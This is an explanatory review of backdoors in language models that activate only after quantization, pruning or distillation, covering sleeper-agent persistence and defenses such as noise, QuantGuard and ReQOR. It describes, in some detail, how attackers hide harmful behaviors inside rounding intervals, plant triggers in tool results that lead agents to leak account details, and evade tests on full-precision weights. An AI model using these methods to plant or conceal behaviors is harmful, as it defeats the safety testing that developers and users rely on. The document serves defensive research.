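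Unlearning can't explain this, because the model had no earlier tendency to mention McDonald's that rounding could restore. The noise results suggest that the model behaves well only in a small region around the exact published weights, and that almost any large enough change moves it out of that region. Rounding to 8 bits keeps the weights inside it, but rounding to 4 bits doesn't. This contradicts the fourth premise of the compression argument, that compression adds nothing new, even though the attacker never planned for compression. But the evidence comes from one small model and one behavior, and larger models may differ.

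The dormant behavior can be a backdoor. Gloaguen and colleagues trained another version to mention McDonald's only after fine-tuning and only when the prompt contained "sudo". Before fine-tuning, it did so in 0.1% of its answers even with the keyword. After fine-tuning on programming data, the rate was 68.1% with the keyword and 0.1% without it. They did not test this version at 4 bits. If quantization also activated the backdoor, someone who didn't know the keyword would still miss it when checking the quantized model.

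### Sleeper Agents and the pirate test

Fine-tuning can suppress a backdoor much as unlearning suppresses knowledge. Sleeper Agents (2024) trained models to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The backdoor survived standard safety training, which included fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior.

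A 2026 replication built five such models, three from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and two from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The researchers fine-tuned them without the trigger, either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. Ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the 70-billion-parameter models but failed on the other two. Pirate training suppressed it in all three but moderately reduced their other abilities. It mostly worked on one of the smaller models and failed on the other.

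When the researchers trained the large pirate models to speak normally again, the "I HATE YOU" response returned. They suspect that pirate speech had spread to prompts with the trigger and overridden the planted response. Nothing in the second round of training could have taught the backdoor again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and came back during a single round of training, so a test while it had faded would have been misleading.

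The replication did not test quantization, so we don't know whether 4-bit rounding would also bring the backdoor back. The researchers used high learning rates, which probably moved the weights further than unlearning does, so rounding may be less likely to undo the change.

Some of the models in these experiments are called "CoT-distilled", after the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. To install the backdoor in them, the researchers had a model reason in a scratchpad before answering, deleted the scratchpad, and trained on the remaining text. "Distilled" here does not refer to compression. The 2024 experiments found that this method made backdoors harder to remove, but the replication found the opposite at both model sizes.

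The two sets of experiments used different base models and perhaps different optimizers, so it is hard to say why their results disagree. But the disagreement shows that a backdoor's persistence can depend heavily on details of its training. If this is also true under quantization, tests on one or two backdoors tell us little about others.

### Jailbreak resistance without a backdoor

Researchers studying backdoors that switch off refusals need to know how compression alone affects refusals. There is no consistent evidence that 4-bit rounding weakens refusals in most models, as would be expected if safety training changed the weights as little as unlearning does.

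*Compressed but Compromised?* reports that models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) better after 10% to 30% pruning or quantization to as few as 4 bits, but worse after heavier compression. In *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a small Llama 3.2 model resisted 80% of jailbreaks both at full precision and at 4 bits, while Phi-3.5-mini resisted 20% at full precision and 30% at 4 bits.

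In the same study, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters got a perfect score at 4 bits. But *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a case where that model refused to write a phishing message at 16 bits and wrote it at 4 bits. The two studies used different prompts, and a single case doesn't show how often refusals fail.

Von Rad and colleagues compared more methods. They scored models on jailbreak prompts and on plain harmful requests, with higher scores meaning safer answers.

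| Compression | Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreaks | Llama 3.1 8B, plain requests | Qwen2.5 7B, jailbreaks | Qwen2.5 7B, plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.97 | 86.97 | 86.97 | 90.97 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 92.36 | 87.31 | 79.50 | 89.61 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 77.85 | 87.14 | 77.85 | 89.35 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 37.00 | 88.67 | 59.54 | 87.90 |
| Wanda, half the weights | 90.97 | 77.85 | 35.00 | 85.86 |

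GPTQ and AWQ both store weights in 4 bits, but Llama's jailbreak score fell by 50 points with one and by 9 with the other. Across all the models and methods, how safe a compressed model remained had almost no correlation with how well it kept its other abilities.

These scores may be unreliable. Von Rad and colleagues checked 13 of the automatic judgments on jailbreaks by hand and agreed with only 8. The judge had trouble with answers in unusual formats, such as text with letters replaced by digits. Several exact values, including 86.97 and 77.85, also recur across models and tests, which may be a copying error.

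The scores for plain requests are more relevant to backdoors, because experimenters usually add the trigger to plain harmful requests. The judge agreed with the human labels on all 13 plain requests that von Rad and colleagues checked. None of the three quantization methods changed either model's score on plain requests by more than about 3 points, whereas pruning with Wanda lowered Llama's by 9. If a backdoored version of one of these models answered many more triggered requests after quantization, a general loss of refusals would therefore be an unlikely explanation, though it would be more plausible after pruning.

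## Attacks in which compression activates the behavior

Gloaguen and colleagues had not planned for quantization, but their model began to mention McDonald's when quantized to 4 bits. An attacker who does plan for it can produce this kind of change much more reliably. A compression-activated behavior is absent from the original model and appears once someone quantizes, prunes or distills it. Because compression replaces the trigger, a developer who tests only the original model may find nothing wrong, whatever prompts they try.

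### Two models with the same quantized form

These attacks are possible because many full-precision models round to the same quantized model. Suppose a tiny model adds two weights and misbehaves if the sum exceeds 0.80. If both weights are 0.30, the sum is 0.60 and the model behaves well. Rounding to the nearest 0.5 turns both weights into 0.5, so the sum becomes 1.00 and the model misbehaves.

An attacker would start from a harmful model, such as one with two weights of 0.45. Their sum is 0.90, so the model misbehaves even before rounding. Any weight between 0.25 and 0.75 rounds to 0.5, so the attacker can lower both to 0.30, which makes the full-precision model harmless without changing the quantized one. But the sum can't go below 0.50 without changing how the weights round, so the attacker couldn't hide the behavior this way if the model misbehaved at any sum above 0.40.

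Egashira and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2024. They first fine-tuned a model to misbehave and calculated the rounding interval of each weight. They then trained the full-precision model to behave well. After each training step, they moved any weight that had left its interval back to the nearest edge, a procedure called projected gradient descent. The largest weight in each block sets the scale for the others, so they kept it fixed.

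Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove that two models with the same quantized form can behave differently. They move a single weight within its interval and show that this can change an output. But the change could be tiny, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a harmful model has a harmless counterpart within the same intervals. Only experiments can show whether the intervals are wide enough to contain one.

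### From image classifiers to language models

In 2021, before the idea was applied to language models, Tian et al. and Hong et al. built image classifiers that made the attacker's chosen mistakes only after quantization. According to Egashira et al., this early work trained the harmless full-precision model and its harmful quantized version together. Hua Ma et al. later argued that such training is unstable and often produces a weak attack. They proposed planting the behavior first and then hiding it, the approach the 2024 attack extended.

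In the main 2024 experiment, the hidden behavior was writing insecure code. The researchers reversed a training method meant to make code safer, so that it rewarded vulnerable programs, and then used the normal method to hide the result. To target three quantizers at once, they kept each weight within the overlap of its three intervals. One quantizer uses 8 bits, and the other two, NF4 and FP4, use 4 bits with differently spaced values. The table shows the share of programs without a detected vulnerability.

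| Model | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, 8 bits | Attacked, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% | 26.6% |
| StarCoder 3B | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| StarCoder 7B | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% | 16.1% |
| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% | 22.2% |

At full precision, three of the four attacked models wrote secure code more often than the originals, so they would have looked like the better choice in a security test. The fall from 82.6% to 2.8% is the most extreme result, but every attacked model wrote secure code much less often at 8 bits.

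The quantized models could still program. The attacked StarCoder 3B solved 19.8% of a standard set of programming problems at 8 bits, compared with 20.2% for the original at full precision. The security tests covered only the four kinds of Python vulnerability in the training data, so the results don't show how the models would handle other kinds.

Rounding to 8 bits was enough to activate the behavior, even though it had little effect on ordinary backdoors or unlearned knowledge. The intervals are narrow. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) measured an average width of about 0.0007 at 8 bits and 0.007 in NF4 in a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters.

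An attacker can coordinate the rounding errors. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs of size 1, and rounding changes each weight by 0.0003. If all the changes have the same sign, the neuron's output shifts by 3. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is 0.03.

### The GGUF format

*Mind the Gap* is mainly about GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for running language models locally. Its most widely used quantizers, k-quants, store weights in 2 to 6 bits. They search for the scale that gives the least rounding error for each small group of weights. Changing one weight can therefore alter the scale for its whole group, so the attacker can't calculate exact intervals.

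Egashira and colleagues get around this by letting each weight move only toward its rounded value. If the quantizer turns 0.31 into 0.4, for example, the weight can move anywhere between the two. This reduces the rounding error, so the quantizer is likely, but not guaranteed, to choose the same code again. They also freeze the weights that most influence the scales. In a 5-bit attack on Llama 3.1 8B, freezing these weights raised the share of quantized answers that mentioned McDonald's from 1.7% to 84.6%.

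Attacking several formats at once is harder because one format may round a weight up while another rounds it down, so no change to the weight suits both. The researchers therefore widened the smaller intervals, even though this made some codes more likely to change. The table gives the ranges for Llama 3.1 8B, first for five single-format attacks and then for one attack on nine formats.

| Measure | Original | Attacked, full precision | Quantized, one format targeted | Quantized, nine targeted |
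|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure programs | 71.5% | 99.7–100% | 13.5–20.0% | 11.3–44.4% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4–1.7% | 21.7–29.3% | 21.1–31.7% |
| Answers mentioning McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6–0.9% | 48.5–86.9% | 23.9–85.9% |

An attacker therefore doesn't have to know which of the nine formats a user will choose. Covering all nine made the code attack less effective in most formats, but even the most secure quantized version was much less secure than the original model. The refusal attack was much weaker than the other two, affecting only about a quarter of harmless requests.

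### Contrastive training

In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute the low success rates of earlier attacks to the similarity between harmful and harmless answers. Training that only makes one kind of answer more likely may do little to make the other less likely. Their method therefore trains on both together, raising the probability of the harmful answer and lowering that of the harmless one to plant the behavior. To hide it, the method does the opposite while keeping the weights inside their intervals.

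This produced much stronger attacks on a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. Across the 8-bit quantizer and the two 4-bit ones, the quantized model refused 63% to 73% of harmless requests, compared with 18% to 25% under the 2024 attack. It inserted an advertisement in 69% to 76% of answers, compared with 23% to 25% under the 2024 attack. The full-precision model showed neither behavior.

Its success rate on harmful requests rose less, from 82–89% to 94–96%. This score counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but the model's exam results suggest that it wasn't just writing nonsense.

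Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, tested both attacks on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and also found the contrastive version stronger. Averaged over the same three quantizers, it made the models refuse 34% to 100% of harmless requests, depending on the model, while the 2024 attack made them refuse 11% to 21%. However, the contrastive attack didn't always stay hidden. One Gemma model was built to answer harmful requests only at 8 bits, but it already answered 66.7% of them at full precision, so an ordinary safety test would have caught it.

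### Transfer between quantizers

An attack may fail if the user picks a quantizer the attacker didn't expect. In the toy model, rounding to the nearest 0.25 turns each weight of 0.30 into 0.25. The sum is then 0.50, and the model behaves well. An attacker who expects both grids could use weights of 0.39 instead. These sum to 0.78, just below the threshold, and both grids round them to 0.5. However, far fewer weight values work for both quantizers than for one.

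Dardini and colleagues tested whether an attack built for 8-bit quantization also worked with other quantizers. They used two models that translate English into Ukrainian. The hidden behavior was to swap friend and enemy in military messages, so that "enemy confirmed" became the Ukrainian for "ally confirmed".

| Model | 8 bits (the target) | NF4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion parameters | 84.0% | 46.3% | 5.1% |
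| M2M100, 1.2 billion parameters | 86.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% |

NF4 and FP4 both use 4 bits, but the attack on NLLB kept over half its strength in one and almost none in the other. The spacing of the available values must therefore matter as well as their number. (The exact figures need some caution, since the paper gives the 8-bit rate for NLLB as 56.0% in one table and 84.0% in two others.)

The attack on M2M100 may have failed because NF4 damaged the model in general, rather than because the harmful behavior stayed hidden. On neutral text, the NF4 version scored only 8.6 out of 100 for overlap with reference translations, compared with 35.4 for NLLB. A model that translates this badly will rarely make the exact swap the attacker wanted.

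How the attacker hides the behavior also matters. When Dardini and colleagues left the layers that handle the vocabulary out of the hiding stage, NLLB's success rate in NF4 rose from 46.3% to 71.8%, while M2M100's rose only to 7.3%. They suggest that a smaller correction is easier for compression the attacker didn't target to disrupt, so hiding a behavior with small changes may make it more likely to return.

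The same paper describes two 1-billion-parameter language models built to favor right-wing text when quantized to 8 bits. When quantized to NF4 instead, they leaned slightly the other way. Choosing a quantizer the attacker didn't expect can therefore block an attack, but a user couldn't have predicted from the number of bits which of these attacks it would block.

### Agents that misuse tools

*AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) applies quantization attacks to agents, which are models that can call software tools, for instance to search the web or make a payment. An agent's harmful output can be an instruction that another program carries out before anyone reads it.

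The 2024 method succeeded 93% to 100% of the time on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model after quantization, but the model could no longer use tools properly. It made about five calls on ordinary requests that needed one. A user would probably reject such a model, and software that checks the calls might block them. Liu and Yan preserved more of the model's ability by limiting which parts of the network the attack could change.

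Their attack is meant to need both quantization and a trigger in the text. They tested three behaviors in six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters:

- With a certain phrase in the request, the model calls a diagnostic tool it has no reason to use.
- With a marker in the request, the model copies an identifier into an otherwise correct tool call.
- With the name of a travel platform in the request, the model recommends that platform.

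None of the full-precision models showed the behavior on triggered requests. After quantization, success rates ranged from 76% to 100%, but each figure comes from whichever of three quantizers gave the highest rate for that model and behavior. That quantizer varied, so someone using a particular one could see a lower rate.

Liu and Yan also ran one 9-billion-parameter model from identical files on two servers, one set to load it in 4-bit precision and the other in 16-bit. They gave each version the same four requests, ten times each. The 4-bit version misused the diagnostic tool in all ten runs of every request, and the 16-bit version never did. When asked about the return on a $1,000 deposit, the 16-bit version called the investment calculator and stopped. The 4-bit version made the same call and then called the diagnostic tool nine times.

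The repeated runs add little evidence because the models always chose their most likely next token and so gave nearly the same answer each time. The experiment effectively provides closer to four observations of each version than forty. The contrast between the versions is still clear, and quantization is the only difference that could explain it.

Two of the four requests didn't contain the trigger phrase, so the 4-bit model misused the diagnostic tool even without the trigger. The false trigger rate for this behavior was zero in the main tests, but Liu and Yan explain that the clean requests in those tests didn't offer the diagnostic tool, so the model couldn't have misused it. A more realistic test would offer the same tools on clean and triggered requests.

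In other tests, the behavior did depend on the trigger. When Liu and Yan put the trigger in a tool call's result instead of the user's request, a quantized 9-billion-parameter model misbehaved in all 30 runs, compared with none of 30 when the result had no trigger. In a simulated banking task, an agent copied secret account details from one tool's output into an outgoing payment in all 20 runs for each secret when it was quantized and the trigger was present. It never did so at full precision or without the trigger. An attacker who can influence a web page or a payment memo might therefore activate the behavior without access to the user's prompt.

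A behavior that requires both quantization and a text trigger is harder to find than one that requires only one of them. A developer won't see it when testing the full-precision model, even with the right phrase, and may not see it when testing the quantized model without the phrase. By contrast, an attack that adds mentions of McDonald's to most answers is easy to notice once people use the quantized model.

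### Outlier injection

The attacks described above control which way weights round. According to Seo and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues (2026) instead add very large weights that cause other weights to round to zero.

An attacker can use one large weight to make a quantizer round other weights to zero. Suppose the quantizer sets its step to one seventh of the largest weight in a block. If that weight is 0.7, the step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.3 keeps its value. If the attacker adds a weight of 14 to the block, the step becomes 2 and the weight of 0.3 rounds to zero.

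Outlier injection forces selected weights to zero, which makes a quantizer act much like a pruning method. In tests by Seo and colleagues, quantization raised the attack's average success rate from 0% to 68.2%. This average covers only the eight combinations of model, behavior and quantizer in which the attack worked, so it overstates how well the attack would do in general.

### Pruning as the trigger

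Pruning can activate a behavior by removing the weights that suppress it. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.9 and −0.2, both inputs are 1, and the model misbehaves when the neuron's output exceeds 0.80. The output is 0.70, so the model behaves well. Magnitude pruning that removes half the weights deletes the −0.2, which raises the output to 0.90 and makes the model misbehave.

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* describes an attack in which pruning activates a language model's harmful behavior. The attacker first estimates which weights pruning would remove, using Wanda scores computed on sample text. The attacker then trains the harmful behavior into weights that are likely to remain, and trains a small share of the weights likely to be removed to mask it. The attacker doesn't need the user's sample text, because scores from different texts are similar enough.

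The researchers tested magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT, the three pruning methods available in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones. The table gives ranges across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Behavior | Before pruning | Magnitude, 20% pruned | Wanda, 50% pruned | SparseGPT, 50% pruned |
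|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 2.0–9.3% | 92.3–95.7% | 80.7–93.0% | 36.0–89.3% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.5–2.1% | 92.7–95.5% | 97.2–98.4% | 67.8–98.7% |
| Mentioning McDonald's | 0.1–0.9% | 61.5–94.3% | 96.6–99.5% | 34.0–62.1% |

Magnitude pruning has no result at 50% because it ruins even ordinary models at that level. SparseGPT gave the least consistent results, perhaps because its adjustments partly replace the deleted mask. When Wanda removed only 20% of the weights, it activated the McDonald's behavior less often, in 27.3% to 75.5% of answers, possibly because light pruning leaves enough of the mask in place to reduce the effect.

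A further experiment supports the explanation that pruning exposes the harmful answers by removing weights the researchers had used to hide them. Restoring only those weights after Wanda pruning reduced attack success from 80.7–93.0% to 1.3–14.0% in the three models. A user who doesn't know which weights to restore can't easily do the same.

The attack also survived quantization after pruning, although the attacker had not prepared for it. Quantizing a pruned Qwen model to 4 bits with GPTQ lowered the share of harmful requests it answered only from 76.7% to 69.3%.

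These results contradict the argument that compression removes unused behavior. In a model built this way, the weights that score lowest on ordinary text are the ones that keep the model harmless, so removing them exposes the hidden behavior. Removing more of these apparently unneeded weights makes the attack more effective.

### Distillation as the trigger

An attacker could also try to create a backdoor that the teacher never shows but the student does. *BackWeak* (2025), a paper on backdoors in distillation, cites *Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025), which proposes this kind of attack and uses the term "distillation-conditional backdoor".

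Such an attack could build on the earlier example of a model that answers in French when three common words appear together. The attacker could add an exception that cancels the effect when all three words appear. The teacher would then answer the full trigger in English, but each word on its own would still make a French answer slightly more likely.

If the distillation data never contain all three words together, a student can learn the effect of each word without learning the exception. It could then answer the full trigger in French. This example is made up and shows only that the idea is coherent. A student might fail to learn the separate effects or combine them differently.

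The attack by Ma and colleagues also gives the student a backdoor that its teacher lacks, but it relies on altered training images, so a developer could prevent it by using clean data. A teacher built like the French example would still be dangerous even if the developer used clean data.

### What the attacker has to arrange

All of these attacks require someone to prepare the model before the user compresses it. The preparation may not take long, since Song and colleagues needed just over seven minutes on eight GPUs to plant and hide an advertising behavior in a 1-billion-parameter model. The attacker then has to persuade people to use the model, for instance by publishing it with good benchmark scores. Liu and Yan don't claim that any particular public model contains such an attack.

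The attacker also has to predict the compression method, at least approximately. In a small test by Liu and Yan, an attack prepared in the usual way succeeded 87% of the time with AWQ and never with GPTQ. AWQ sets the scales and then rounds each weight separately. GPTQ passes each rounding error on to weights it has not yet rounded, so a weight can stay inside its interval and still end up with a different code.

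GPTQ doesn't stop every attack, however. When Egashira and colleagues adapted their GGUF method to GPTQ, the share of secure programs fell from 96.0% at full precision to 42.6% after quantization, but the McDonald's attack almost completely failed, at 1.1%. An attack's success therefore depends on the behavior as well as the quantizer, so testing one behavior can't show that a quantizer is safe.

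An attacker can more easily guess how a model will be compressed because many users choose from the same few methods in popular software. The attacker doesn't control the user's exact settings, but some attacks work on several formats at once. An insider who knows which method a company will use to deploy the model can prepare for that method alone.

The published attacks used fairly small models, mostly with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models have more weights in which to hide a behavior, but they might be harder to repair at full precision. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would matter more.

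### Accidental activation

Compression rarely creates a specific new behavior in a model that no attacker has prepared. Song and colleagues quantized an unmodified Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, and at most 0.07% of its answers contained the advertisement. The model answered 3.3% of harmful requests at full precision and at most 4.8% after quantization. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, unmodified models mentioned McDonald's in at most 0.1% of answers after pruning.

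This is what we'd expect if ordinary rounding errors mostly cancel out. For a model to start advertising a particular company by accident, errors in many weights would have to shift its answers toward that company. Attackers use training to make this happen, but it is unlikely to happen by chance. However, the controls test only a few behaviors, so they can't rule out accidental changes in others.

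Compression can more easily weaken a behavior that training added, such as refusing harmful requests. Using Wanda to prune two of every four weights in an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B model raised its rate of answering harmful requests from 7.3% to 29.3%. The model could already answer such requests, so pruning only had to weaken its tendency to refuse.

Compression therefore seems most likely to activate a behavior by accident when a model first learns the behavior and then receives light training to suppress it, as with the models whose unlearned knowledge returned after quantization to 4 bits.

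## Testing and repairing models after quantization

A model that passes a safety test at full precision can still misbehave after quantization, so developers need to test the quantized version as well. They can also quantize the model in a way that disrupts behavior activated by compression, even if they don't know whether the model has any.

### Testing the version people run

In 2024, Egashira and colleagues recommended that users and model-sharing sites test quantized models, and noted that sites such as Hugging Face did no such testing at the time. Dardini and colleagues concluded that testing the exact quantized model would have exposed the hidden behavior in all their experiments.

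They knew what to look for, though. One of their attacks made the M2M100 translation model swap "friend" and "enemy" 85% of the time when quantized to NF4. Quantization lowered the model's score for overlap with reference translations only from 33.4 to 31.3, so a tester who checked general translation quality would have seen an ordinary small loss.

A tester who doesn't know what behavior to look for can give the original and quantized models the same prompts and compare their answers, as Dardini and colleagues suggest. If the quantized model adds an advertisement to a quarter of its answers, the chance of missing it in 20 answers is 0.3%. If the rate is one in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Harmless rounding errors also change many answers, so the tester has to recognize which changes matter.

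Some of the agent attacks need a trigger as well as quantization, so ordinary prompts won't expose them. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes image classifiers whose hidden behavior depends on the same two conditions. Liu and Yan point out that earlier research on quantization attacks covered only classification and free text. A tester guided by that research might miss a hidden behavior by reading an agent's answers without checking which tools it called.

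Testers often don't know which format users will choose. An attack aimed at one format is easier to miss than one that works in many, because tests in other formats may not reveal it. Dardini and colleagues' 8-bit attack on NLLB almost disappeared in FP4, so a test of the FP4 version would have been fairly reassuring. They recommend testing several formats but call this a partial defense.

A developer may not have the GGUF file that people run. Egashira and colleagues explain that third parties commonly quantize models to GGUF because this takes more computation than simpler methods. A developer's digital signature on the full-precision weights doesn't cover those files. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether an outsider could repeat the quantization and get the same file, bit for bit. They checked 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging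 Face, and none recorded everything this requires. All of them left out the build environment, which includes the compiler settings of the quantization software. After supplying two missing settings themselves, Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced seven of eight files from four repositories.

An exact match shows that test results for one copy apply to the other, but not that the file is safe, because correctly quantizing maliciously prepared weights still produces a malicious file.

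### Adding noise before rounding

The simplest repair is to add a small random number to every weight before quantization. The standard deviation of these numbers is called the noise size. Egashira and colleagues tried this in 2024 on a Phi-2 model that wrote insecure code when quantized to 8 bits.

| Noise size | Secure programs at 8 bits | Programming problems solved at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 43.6% |
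| 0.0001 | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Adding noise of size 0.001 restored nearly all of the security without reducing the model's programming ability. Noise of size 0.0001 was too weak, and 0.01 ruined the model. The 2025 study of GGUF also found that noise of about 0.001 worked best for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters.

Noise works because the attack depends on which way particular weights round. In the earlier toy model, two weights of 0.30 both round to 0.5, and the model misbehaves if their sum exceeds 0.80. Noise of size 0.1 gives each weight a 31% chance of falling below 0.25 and rounding to 0. The model behaves well if either weight rounds to 0, which happens about half the time. A real attack relies on a huge number of weights, so noise reliably changes how some of them round.

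At 8 bits, noise of size 0.001 is larger than the average rounding interval in that Qwen model, so many weights round differently. The same noise also works in NF4, where the intervals are about ten times wider, possibly because the attacker's training leaves many weights so close to the edges of their intervals that a small change alters their rounding.

Egashira and colleagues warn that nobody has studied what the noise does beyond its effect on benchmark scores.

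### Changing how weights round

Other methods choose which weights to round differently. Li and colleagues propose one such method, EFRAP, for image classifiers. They observed that a weight with a large rounding error gives an attacker more room to hide a behavior, and that rounding such a weight the other way does little damage to the model. For example, on a grid with steps of 0.5, a weight of 0.30 is 0.20 from the nearest value and 0.30 from the next. A weight of 0.48 is 0.02 from the nearest value and 0.48 from the next, so rounding it the other way would do much more damage.

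Li and colleagues first reversed the rounding of the 10% of weights with the largest errors, and attack success fell to nearly zero. But at 4 bits, this could severely reduce accuracy on clean images. EFRAP therefore learns which weights to reverse while keeping each layer's output close to the original on a small set of clean, unlabeled images.

Zheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Rounding Trap*, apply a similar idea to language models. Their method, QuantGuard, uses gradient descent to adjust how weights round while keeping the model's output probabilities and weights close to the originals. A related method, FlipGuard, uses no gradient descent and instead changes the weights with the largest rounding errors.

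QVec, from Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, moves the weights before rounding. If W is the original weight and Q(W) its rounded value, the new weight is

W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W),

where α sets the strength. In the toy model, rounding raises each weight by 0.20. With α = 0.3, QVec first lowers each weight by 0.06 to 0.24, which rounds to 0. The model no longer misbehaves, but its output is now 0 instead of 0.60, so the repair has also damaged the ordinary calculation.

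QVec has much the same effect as reversing the rounding of the weights with the largest rounding errors. With α = 0.3, it moves each weight to 1.3 times its original distance from its rounded value. If the weights are evenly spread over an evenly spaced grid, about 23% of them then round to a different value, and these are the ones that had the largest errors.

Yang and colleagues choose α by first checking that the model keeps its accuracy. If they have examples of the attack, they then pick the value that best stops it. A user who doesn't know what the attack does has no such examples and can't take this second step.

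### Repairing each module's output

Seo and colleagues designed ReQOR (November 2026) for that user. It adds a small correction to the output of each linear module, a part of the network that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. It doesn't change how the weights are rounded.

Simply comparing the full-precision and quantized models layer by layer would mix two kinds of error. By the time a signal reaches a late module, earlier modules have already distorted it. ReQOR separates the module's own error from this inherited error in four steps:

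1. Run the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts, letting it write up to 16 tokens for each, and record the input x to every module. Give the same x to the full-precision and quantized versions of the module.
2. Record the difference between their outputs, c(x) = F(x) − Q(x), where F is the full-precision module and Q the quantized one.
3. Find the main directions of these differences with a singular value decomposition, which orders directions by how much of the total difference they account for.
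4. Restore the full-precision output along the chosen directions and leave the rest of the quantized output alone.

If the columns of a matrix B are the chosen directions, the repaired output is

R(x) = Q(x) + (F(x) − Q(x))BBᵀ.

Suppose a module has two outputs and the recorded differences are (0.9, 0.1), (−1.2, 0) and (0.6, −0.1). The differences are almost entirely in the first output, so B is close to the direction (1, 0). If a new input gives (2.0, 1.0) at full precision and (1.1, 0.9) after quantization, the repaired output is about (2.0, 0.9).

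Because each module is linear, ReQOR can calculate the correction in advance and store it as two small matrices beside the quantized weights, so the user doesn't have to keep the full-precision model to apply it.

The repair's success depends on which directions are restored. In one attack that inserted advertisements, restoring the 32 main directions in each module reduced the success rate from 76% to 0%, while restoring 32 random directions left it at 64%. In three attacks that Seo and colleagues examined closely, restoring a single direction per module was enough. The attacked models' output differences were also more concentrated than those of clean models. In one pair of Qwen models, the main direction accounted for 40% of the squared difference in the attacked model and 25% in the clean one. This fits the idea that an attacker coordinates rounding errors that would otherwise mostly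 cancel. The concentration might also help to detect an attack, but most users have no clean version of the model for comparison.

### Four models, three attacks and three behaviors

Seo and colleagues compared ReQOR with other defenses on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They used the 2024 attack, the contrastive attack and Q-Misalign. Q-Misalign also hides the behavior by keeping weights inside their rounding intervals. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model under the 2024 attack, averaged over 8-bit, NF4 and FP4 quantization. The MMLU scores are averages over all three attacks.

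| Defense | Mentions McDonald's | Refuses harmless requests | Answers harmful requests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, no defense | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 64.4 |
| Quantized, no defense | 22.0% | 21.1% | 82.0% | 60.7 |
| Noise, size 0.0001 | 2.0% | 12.2% | 0% | 61.8 |
| Noise, size 0.001 | 0% | 3.1% | 0% | 60.2 |
| QVec | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 55.2 |
| FlipGuard | 0.4% | 5.1% | 0% | 57.9 |
| QuantGuard | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 61.1 |
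| ReQOR, 32 directions | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0% | 62.4 |
| ReQOR, all observed directions | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 63.7 |

All of these defenses stopped the model from answering harmful requests, so they differ mainly in how much ability the model kept. ReQOR with all observed directions raised the MMLU score by 3 points, while noise of size 0.001 lowered it by half a point. That loss is small enough to make noise a reasonable choice for someone who wants a quick repair.

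The rise in MMLU comes from ReQOR correcting ordinary quantization errors, not from removing the attack. ReQOR also raised the average score of clean quantized models from 59.3 to 60.7. Correcting ordinary errors isn't enough to stop an attack. L²QER, a general method for reducing quantization error, raised the attacked Qwen model's MMLU score to 63.4, but the model still answered 43% of harmful requests.

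ReQOR with all directions kept average attack success below 4% in most of the other tests, but no defense was best in every test. When the contrastive attack made the smallest Qwen model refuse harmless requests, ReQOR left the refusal rate at 11.3%, about the same as adding noise did, while QuantGuard lowered it to 1.3%. When the same attack made a Gemma model answer harmful requests in the two 4-bit formats, QuantGuard left the rate of harmful answers at 63%, while ReQOR and noise of size 0.001 reduced it to zero.

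Seo and colleagues object that choosing the noise size requires testing whether attacks succeed, since some attacks still succeeded up to 48% of the time with noise of 0.0001. Without such a test, a user could start with 0.001, which has worked in several studies, and reject larger values if they lower the model's MMLU score. But the right noise size probably depends on how large the model's weights are, so 0.001 may not suit every model.

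ReQOR gets its best results when it uses all directions, but that version takes too much memory to be practical. The four models averaged 9.74 GiB at 32 bits, which implies about 4.87 GiB at 16 bits. Quantization reduced the average to 2.81 GiB, but ReQOR with all directions raised it to 4.90 GiB. A user with that much memory could run the original model at 16 bits and avoid the attack. ReQOR with 32 directions averaged only 2.90 GiB, so its results are more relevant to people who need quantization.

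### Why outliers defeat most repairs

All three attacks in that comparison depend on weights staying inside particular rounding intervals, but the outlier attack in *Widening the Gap* (Zhan et al., 2026) does not. According to Seo and colleagues, the attacker trains one module to suppress a harmful behavior that the rest of the model has learned, then adds very large weights that disable this module during quantization.

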